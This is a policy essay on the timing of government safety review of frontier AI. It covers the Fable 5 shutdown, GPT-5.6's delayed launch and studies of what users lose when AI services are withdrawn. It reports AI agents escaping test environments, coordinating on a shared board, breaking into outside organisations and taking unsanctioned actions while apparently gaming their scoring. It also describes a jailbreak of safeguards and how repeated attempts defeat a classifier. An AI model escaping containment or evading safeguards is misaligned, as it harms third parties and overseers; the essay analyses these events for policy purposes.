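Most arguments about the timing of safety review assume that harm begins when outsiders get access to the model. That is true of misuse, unless outsiders steal the model. OpenAI distinguishes misuse from unauthorised action by the model itself, which can begin as soon as somebody runs the model with tools and a connection to other computers.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own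 evaluations, because a mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet.

Government testing has also put outsiders at risk. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. The institute had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the instructions did not specify how the agents could use that access, which UK AISI considers a possible contributing cause. UK AISI kept the internet off for Zero Energy. Testing dangerous capabilities with reduced safeguards is itself risky, and a government that wants more of this testing has to account for that risk when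 it plans early reviews.

The law mostly looks elsewhere. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how the main American and European rules and proposals of 2025 treat models that a developer uses only within the company:

- The EU AI Act seems to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but the provider largely decides which later changes are big enough to require a new assessment.
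- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law signed in December 2025, mention internal use explicitly. Neither defines when use is "extensive" enough to count or provides independent checks of what the developer reports.
- A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have officials test for loss of human control, yet they could enforce it only once a company released the system externally.

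Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to product law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger comes from the sale. But a company's internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than the versions customers get, including access to the company's own code and training runs. Outsiders see none of this unless the company tells them.

These incidents are a better argument for starting safety review earlier than for giving up on pre-release review, because waiting until after release would have been even later and would not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI has partly accepted this argument for itself. In August, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model during training and evaluation, while also planning tests with government agencies.

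Moving the same test to an earlier date would achieve little, because a model in training changes from week to week and a score from June may not describe the model in July. Inspectors should first check whether the developer can contain whatever it is training, including whether the test environment is really closed, whether anyone is watching the agents, and how quickly staff can stop them. They can do this before the most dangerous runs begin, without knowing exactly how capable the finished model will be. Brundage and colleagues favour this kind of company-wide audit, combined with continuous monitoring of the parts that change quickly.

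Such inspections would also be more intrusive than testing a nearly finished product. Officials would need access to a company's security arrangements and unreleased work, presumably under a statute, and a leak could be damaging. They would have to accept much of what the company told them without being able to verify it. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, of which only the highest could rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

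## Two American interventions of June 2026 compared

Government testers had examined Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, but the Commerce Department forced it off the market three days later. Two weeks after that, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, before its public release. Officials worried about cyberattacks in both cases, and some of the same people handled both. The two cases are the closest thing so far to a comparison of late and early action on frontier AI.

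### The earlier dispute over Mythos Preview

The June events followed an argument about an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack, and the company thought it too dangerous for general sale. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could fix their products before attackers found the same flaws.

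At the end of April, Anthropic planned to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120, and the White House told the company that it disagreed with the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials were concerned about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint".

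The security concern was reasonable, since access can leak from any organisation that has it. But each organisation can also use its access to repair its own software, and a company whose product runs on millions of computers protects all its customers when it does. Whether giving access to 70 more organisations makes the world safer therefore depends heavily on which organisations they are, and can't be judged from the total number alone.

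The argument soon turned to particular organisations. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and that the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The *Washington Post* reported that one was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. Other press accounts named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

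According to the *Post*, the episode damaged trust so badly that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the government was already considering this remedy when the flaw was discovered.

### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected.

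Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards while testing it that week, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and Jassy did so the same day. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also stressed his concern about the cyber skills of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. Axios found that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

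Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ on how much warning Anthropic had, though both put it at less than a day. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent his letter at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

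In the letter, Lutnick barred Anthropic "until further notice" from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, wherever they were, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone, including Americans.

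The government apparently wanted the models taken offline. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant a shutdown, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The restriction on foreigners seems to have been a legal means to a general shutdown. Restricting only foreigners would have been an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same technique.

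The jailbreak is a weaker explanation for the inclusion of Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but the partners using Mythos 5 were allowed to work with fewer safeguards. The earlier dispute over who was getting access is a better explanation, though no official has publicly given it as the reason.

### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks gave the administration's side on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted cyber skills of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly", Sacks wrote, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He described what the jailbreak enabled as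 the "operability of a cyber weapon", in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to the company, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that requiring every developer to withdraw a model over a jailbreak like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

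Both accounts say that the government asked Anthropic to act, Anthropic kept the model available, and the order followed. They disagree about how dangerous the flaw was and whether the request was fair. Nobody could have repaired the flaw in 90 minutes, since the repair took more than a week of work with government testers, but Anthropic could have paused access while it investigated. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have avoided the order, and complained of a "lack of seriousness" at the company.

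Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 when tested. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could also do this, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

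These results count strongly against the claim that Amazon's examples amounted to a new weapon. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because flaws that are easy to find don't show which model is more capable. If the same prompt also worked on software with deeply hidden flaws, Fable 5 might find some that the other models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but a comparison limited to the vulnerabilities in the report cannot establish that.

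Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the government, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to Fortune (2026), she said the whole technique amounted to the words "Fix this code". She thought the researchers had asked for help that people defending their systems need every day. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her, but unlike most commentators, she had seen the evidence.

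### The security leaders' letter

On Sunday, June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that more than 40 people had signed by that evening. Two days later, nearly 150 had. The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and to commit to an open and scientific process for judging AI risks. Moussouris was among the first to sign, so the letter and her review are not fully independent evidence.

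The signatories accepted that models of this class are good at finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. They argued that other leading models have the same problem Amazon had found, and that removing Fable 5 hurts defenders more than attackers. These arguments are in tension, because defenders lose little if other models do the same work equally well. If Fable 5 is much better, defenders lose more, but a way around its safeguards also matters more.

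The arguments can be reconciled if the jailbreak unlocked only ordinary skills while defenders lost access to extraordinary ones. This explanation fits Mythos 5, which vetted partners used with fewer restrictions. It fits Fable 5 less well, because Anthropic had deliberately set that model's safeguards to block many harmless security requests. The case for an early return was therefore strongest for Mythos 5, which the government restored first.

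### Nineteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's senior engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but their talks had ended by Tuesday, June 16, with the controls still in place. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many specialists say no developer knows how to build these. If that was the demand, Anthropic could not have met it, and the eventual settlement required much less.

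The US official who described the talks to Axios said Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA found the first changes inadequate, so the company made more. The agency heads then approved the result one by one.

Lutnick relaxed the controls on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter in which he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick cited "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches someone who should not have it, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world on July 1.

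Accounts of the episode therefore differ by a day or so. The controls lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, and users of Fable 5 went 19 days without it, from June 12 to July 1. Axios calls it a "20-day showdown", which fits if both June 12 and July 1 are counted. The approved American users of Mythos 5 lost access for about two weeks. Some foreign Glasswing partners waited longer, because Anthropic was still negotiating their access when Fable 5 returned.

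### The repaired safeguards

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise Amazon's technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that the rest yield too little detail to help an attacker. The second claim matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, although repeated attempts also make the user easier to spot.

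The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic gives no figure, but a small error rate can matter when nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 in a million requests are attempts to misuse the technique. The classifier stops 99 of these. If it also blocks an extra 0.1 per cent of the harmless requests, it interrupts about 1,000, or about ten for every attack it stops.

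When the repair blocks a request, the user still gets an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, an attacker who tried Amazon's examples after the repair could get much the same help from Opus 4.8. The repair prevents harm only to the extent that the technique would have given attackers better help than Opus 4.8 does, and the published tests don't show whether it would have.

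Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary, not CAISI's own wording, and it seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI rejected the first repairs. Both could be true if the safeguards were strong overall but had one gap that officials wanted closed. Even so, if CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the case for an emergency order looks weak.

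The Commerce Department has also relied on CAISI's authority. At a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export office, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his office had done this analysis, he said this was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that no interagency review had preceded the letter and said none was required. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick signed on Friday, so any new test of the reported flaw must have been quick. Only CAISI's written findings from that week could show how much it knew.

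Anthropic also made broader promises. It will give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance skills relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own engineers on hand. It will report serious jailbreaks to the government and supply computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote in his letter of June 30, quoted by Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, that the company had also agreed to inform the government of "any malicious activity". Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so none of this was entirely new, but the government got considerably more early access than it had before the order.

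### Who lost access

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model was three days old, so that figure is better read as the number of people who could have used it than the number who relied on it. The order covered only the two new models, so customers could go back to the older Anthropic models they had been using the week before.

The documented disruption mainly affected users with unusual needs, such as Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued over the order. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access for two weeks. Allied governments and companies lost a model they had hoped to use to defend their networks.

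Some costs outlasted the order. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that AI developers and their customers consider internal controls to check users' nationality. A company that builds such checks will pay for them every year, even if no similar letter comes. But if one did, a developer that could identify its foreign users would not have to shut out everyone else.

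### GPT-5.6 and the request to wait

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. The Information reported that on Wednesday, June 24, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that only a small group of partners would get the model at first, at the government's request. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick spoke to Altman the same day and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

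The source said that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. This was at least consistent with what an official told Axios on the weekend after the Fable order, that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. OpenAI's own results put GPT-5.6 in that class. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest of the three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. It also reports that Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on either by itself.

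On June 26, OpenAI opened all three versions to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, but OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. If officials could refuse a customer, the arrangement was close to a licence, and Altman seems to have seen it that way. He thought extensive safety testing was a reasonable idea but added, in a post quoted by CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

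Officials cited no legal power for the request and may have had none. The agencies had not yet written the voluntary framework that the executive order of June 2 called for, and the order's testing window comes before trusted partners get a model. Here, the partners already had the model, and the public waited while officials continued testing. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* points out that OpenAI waited less than the order's 30 days, but those days apply before partners get access. Including the month of previews, the government had GPT-5.6 for about six weeks before the public did.

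OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and the best route to a wide release, and said it should not become the normal practice. It may well have meant this, and a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown. But OpenAI also made its decision less than two weeks after Lutnick had taken a rival's best models off the market. At the July hearing, Kessler said that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path set out in the executive order, so a request from officials with those tools is voluntary only in a narrow sense.

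Axios reported that CAISI tested the model further, OpenAI met officials again, and the administration gave its approval around July 7. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. The 13-day wait was close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for in a memo to staff.

Almost everyone had to wait, including ChatGPT's users, most businesses and software developers, and any cyber defenders outside the chosen companies. They lost nothing they already had, but the delay cost some of them money. OpenAI says that Terra, the middle version, performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the cost, so a firm that spent $10,000 a month on GPT-5.5 and could have switched on June 26 paid about $2,200 more than it needed to. Officials had some reason to hold back Terra, even though it was roughly as good as a model already on sale, because OpenAI also reported strong gains in cyber skills for all three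 versions.

The preview was also useful because OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards would get in the way of legitimate users, and about 20 companies could tell it before the wider release. Anthropic got this kind of feedback about its own safeguards in public.

### The two cases side by side

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact before launch | Government testing of the safeguards; notice of the launch | About a month of previews |
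| Notice of the restriction | Hours | At least two days before the limited launch |
| Form | Binding licence requirement | Request |
| Reasons | None in the letter; Sacks gave some on X the next day | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
| Users affected | Everyone with access | Everyone except about 20 companies |
| Delay | 19 days for Fable 5; about 14 for approved users of Mythos 5 | 13 days |
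| Safeguards changed | New classifier | None that OpenAI's June announcement attributes to officials |
| Chance to appeal | Licence application to the same department; a lawsuit | No formal procedure; OpenAI could decline and take the consequences |

Judged only by how long the public went without a better model, the two interventions had similar effects. The late intervention left the public without Fable 5 for 19 days, compared with 13 days without GPT-5.6 after the early one, and people used older models both times. The late intervention also produced the only documented change to a safeguard.

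The two interventions differed far more in how they were carried out. OpenAI knew about the restriction before launch, could tell customers to expect a wide release within weeks, and didn't have to withdraw access from anyone. Anthropic had to cut off paying customers in an evening and could not tell them when the models would return. Much of that difference comes from timing, since nobody can warn existing customers of a shutdown that begins at once. But some of it comes from Lutnick's choices. Even after release, he could have written down his reasons, set an expiry date, or confined the order to Fable 5.

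The government published little of its reasoning in either case. The public learned the wording of Lutnick's letter because Bloomberg obtained a copy, and an anonymous source explained why officials held back GPT-5.6. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at the July hearing, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. His complaint applies at least as well to an unpublished request, since there is no letter that could leak. In June, acting before release seemed to provide better notice than acting after wide adoption, but it was hardly more open, and OpenAI had no more of an independent appeal than Anthropic did.

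### Why the comparison is weak evidence

The most obvious difference between the two companies is that the administration was already quarrelling with Anthropic. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and in October 2025 Sacks had accused it of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order when it came out. OpenAI had no such history, and Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in France that month. Given these relations, the government might have sent Anthropic a harsh letter and OpenAI a polite request regardless of whether their models had already been released.

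The restriction on GPT-5.6 is some evidence against pure favouritism, because it held back a model from a company that officials liked. But only Anthropic received a binding order, and officials took no action against the other public models that, according to Anthropic and its defenders, could do what Amazon had reported. A plainer difference is that an outside company had reported a specific flaw in Fable 5, and nobody is known to have done the same for GPT-5.6.

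The first intervention affected the second, because OpenAI negotiated knowing what had happened to Anthropic, so the two cases are not independent. OpenAI's smooth cooperation may show that early review is easier, or that companies cooperate after watching a rival lose its best product, and two cases are too few to tell which.

The model's age is an even bigger problem for studying embedded systems. Hardly anyone could have rebuilt their work around Fable 5 in three days, so the order can show how abruptly the government is willing to act, but not what happens when a hospital or bank loses a model it has used for two years.

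The Fable case counts against one common argument for early review, that it makes late intervention unnecessary. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak. Amazon then found what Anthropic calls a narrow one, which doesn't contradict the earlier result. But nobody had agreed beforehand whether a narrow jailbreak would justify withdrawing the model, so the earlier tests could not settle the dispute on June 12.

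After the shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how far the help goes beyond what existing tools provide, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could learn of it. Amazon's technique would score low on added help if Anthropic's tests are right, and low on range of attacks if it is as narrow as Anthropic says. It would probably score high on ease of discovery, and perhaps on ease of use, because it consisted of a three-word request that soon appeared in the press. The draft does not yet specify what total would justify taking a model offline.

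## What happens when an AI service in use is restricted or withdrawn

No study seems to have measured what users lost when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5. GitHub suspended the model in Copilot, its programming assistant, the same day but kept Anthropic's older models available (GitHub, 2026). Better evidence comes from services that people had used for longer, such as ChatGPT in Italy.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

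On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a fault had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. OpenAI repaired the fault within days, but at the end of the month Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing the user's data, so OpenAI blocked access throughout Italy. It risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide sales. OpenAI restored access on April 28, after adding age checks to keep out children under 13 and a way for users to object to training on their data.

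The block came without warning and applied only in Italy, which makes it unusually useful to economists. They can compare the change there with the change in similar countries over the same days, a method called *difference-in-differences*.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examines Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT by comparing programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using a sample of about 8,200 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software on a given day fell by about half for two working days after the ban, then recovered. Programmers who listed no affiliation showed no change, and broader measures of output did not change in either group.

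The two economists also found that Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of the hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent over the week.

The fall of one half is still widely repeated, but Kreitmeir and Raschky have replaced the paper that reported it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used a larger sample of more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and examined four working days on each side of the block. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Italian programmers did close fewer "issues" (the bug reports and requests attached to a project), with a fall of about a third of the average rate, which was low to begin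 with.

Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to be active on the first two working days, after which the effect shrank, and project owners accepted more of their code. The evidence that their work got better is statistically stronger than the evidence that they did more of it. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing beginners down.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent, and novices' productivity fell the most. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages during the block, and reviewed and discussed one another's work more once access returned.

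Both results could be right if beginners gained from a few days without bad advice and then got stuck on problems that ChatGPT would have solved. But neither study tested this explanation, and a 6.4 per cent fall is small enough for holidays to matter. Losing one working day in a month of 20 cuts working time by 5 per cent, and April 25 is a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France.

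The averages also include people who never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of the programmers used it and only they lost output, a 6.4 per cent average fall means users lost an average of about 26 per cent. The block left GitHub Copilot available, so the studies measured the loss of one assistant, not of AI in general. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that the block was short and some programmers may have evaded it, but Bonabi and colleagues report checks suggesting that evasion made little difference to their results.

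### Share prices and financial analysts

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines share prices, rather than output, during Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT. It pairs 228 Italian companies with 228 others in the European Union and Britain of similar size, profitability and industry. Shares of Italian companies in the industries most exposed to generative AI, information and professional services, did about 9 per cent worse over the four weeks than the comparison implied. Small and young companies also did worse than large and old ones. The Italian market as a whole did not move detectably.

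The 9 per cent is too large to be the cost of four weeks without ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about disruption. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6 per cent of its value if it lost an entire month's profit. Investors may have feared stricter regulation for years to come, which would fit the lack of notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Something else may also have happened to these industries in Italy that month.

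The findings on financial analysts are more convincing because they compare people following the same company. During the block, analysts in Italy became about 11 percentage points less likely than foreign analysts to issue a forecast in a given month. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds that the Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text and that forecasts became less accurate. Its abstract does not mention the 9 per cent figure.

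### Whether people now depend more on AI

All of this happened four months after ChatGPT's public release. Outages provide later evidence because they also come without warning, though they last hours instead of weeks. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that trading in American shares fell during ChatGPT outages. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, which lasted about two hours on average, according to SUFE's *Generative AI and the stock market*. Singapore Management University, where the three work, puts the fall at roughly 10 per cent of average volume.

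*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) used 21 outages from 2023 and 2024 and compared each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trading by private investors fell by 5.6 per cent. The earlier study by Cheng and colleagues found a 10 per cent fall, but the difference does not show that dependence has declined, because that study counted all investors' trades. Its figure looks surprisingly high beside the newer one, since professional investors have many other tools.

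He also found that markets worked better in some respects while ChatGPT was down. Prices fluctuated about 9 per cent less and trading became slightly cheaper, apparently because private investors stopped making the same trades at the same time. Since less activity is not always harmful, a study that measures only activity will overstate the harm from an outage.

Programmers have probably come to rely on AI much more since 2023. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that, in the projects it followed, the share of code changes credited to AI agents rose from 1.6 per cent in December 2025 to 6.7 per cent in March 2026. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 programmers, estimates that successive AI tools together raised the number of code changes by 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. If every tool vanished and programmers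 went back to working as before, code changes would fall by about 64 per cent and releases, which are closer to what customers notice, by 23 per cent. If a government withdrew only one company's model, the loss would be smaller, at least for teams that could switch to another.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of AI services in South Korea to avoid them for four working days and keep a diary. Participants postponed tasks, accepted lower standards or worked overtime. One said she would not have joined if she had had a programming assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. But some found that colleagues gave better help than the AI, and several felt that they understood their work better. The group was tiny, most of its members were students, and everyone knew that the services would be back within the week.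 People who expect a service to return can wait, so a permanent withdrawal might be harder for them at first, but it would also give them a reason to learn to work without it.

Complaint counts are a poor substitute for studies of what users lose when an AI service is unavailable, because the counts depend on both the number of users and the reliability of the service. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, users filed almost 315,000 reports of problems with Claude in the first quarter of 2026, compared with almost none in early 2025. Over roughly the same period, the typical daily number for ChatGPT fell by nearly half while its audience grew.

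### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In March 2026, the Pentagon decided to remove Claude, which it was already using, and allowed time to replace it. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses".

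On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. According to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, contractors also had to certify that they were not using Claude in military work, but they could keep using it for everything else.

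The courts have disagreed about this partly because the Pentagon relied on two laws. One requires a threat of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In August, a California judge held that a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith does not fit that description. The other law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. On September 25, two of three appeals judges in Washington held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

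The most visible harm was to Anthropic. The appeals court had accepted in the spring that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm while the case continued. It still refused to suspend the ban, because it saw that harm as mainly financial and the Pentagon was buying for a war. Contractors had to find where they used Claude and replace it. The Pentagon lost a model its staff already knew, though substitutes existed. Within a day of the government's public break with Anthropic in February, OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

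The 180 days ended on September 2. More than three weeks later, ETV Bharat reported that the ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude, so the work was apparently unfinished. Neither the Pentagon nor its contractors seem to have published the cost of replacing it, so it is hard to tell how much the phase-out helped.

The phase-out is also hard to reconcile with the reason for the ban. Hegseth found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, yet the order allowed Claude to remain for up to six months. If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would change the model so that it failed during an operation, that danger continued throughout the phase-out. Officials may have judged that removing Claude overnight was even more dangerous, which would be a sensible reason for delay but would make the threat look less urgent. Removing Claude ends the Pentagon's dependence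 on Anthropic's restrictions, but the Pentagon still depends on outside suppliers, any of which could also change a model.

### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules on AI services that imitate a human personality took effect on July 15, 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person step in if a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the date approached. These agents were assistants to which users had given a name and a character.

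Providers therefore had about half a year to prepare after the draft was published, while many users may have had only days or weeks after the companies' announcements. The draft allowed human-like services under certain conditions, but switching off a feature can be cheaper than monitoring millions of private conversations. Similarly, an order about data led to a national shutdown in Italy, and a restriction on foreigners led to Fable 5 being withdrawn from everyone. A narrowly written rule may disrupt service for many people if the company cannot apply it narrowly or does not want to pay to do so.

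The loss mostly affected people who had designed these agents or talked to them regularly. They could move to an ordinary assistant for help with work, but a character with months of shared history is much harder to replace. Nobody seems to have measured whether emotional dependence declined. Some users probably spent less time with artificial companions, but others could recreate them with an open-weight model, where no provider would suggest a break or notice a threat of suicide.

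### OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. No government ordered it to, so the case isn't evidence about governments' legal authority, but it shows how users react to different amounts of notice. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users complained of losing a tool they had learned to work with, and others of losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, and chief executive Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before any later withdrawal.

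OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for the second time on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could mean several hundred thousand people. The percentage also makes demand look weaker than it was, because only paying customers could choose the model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice.

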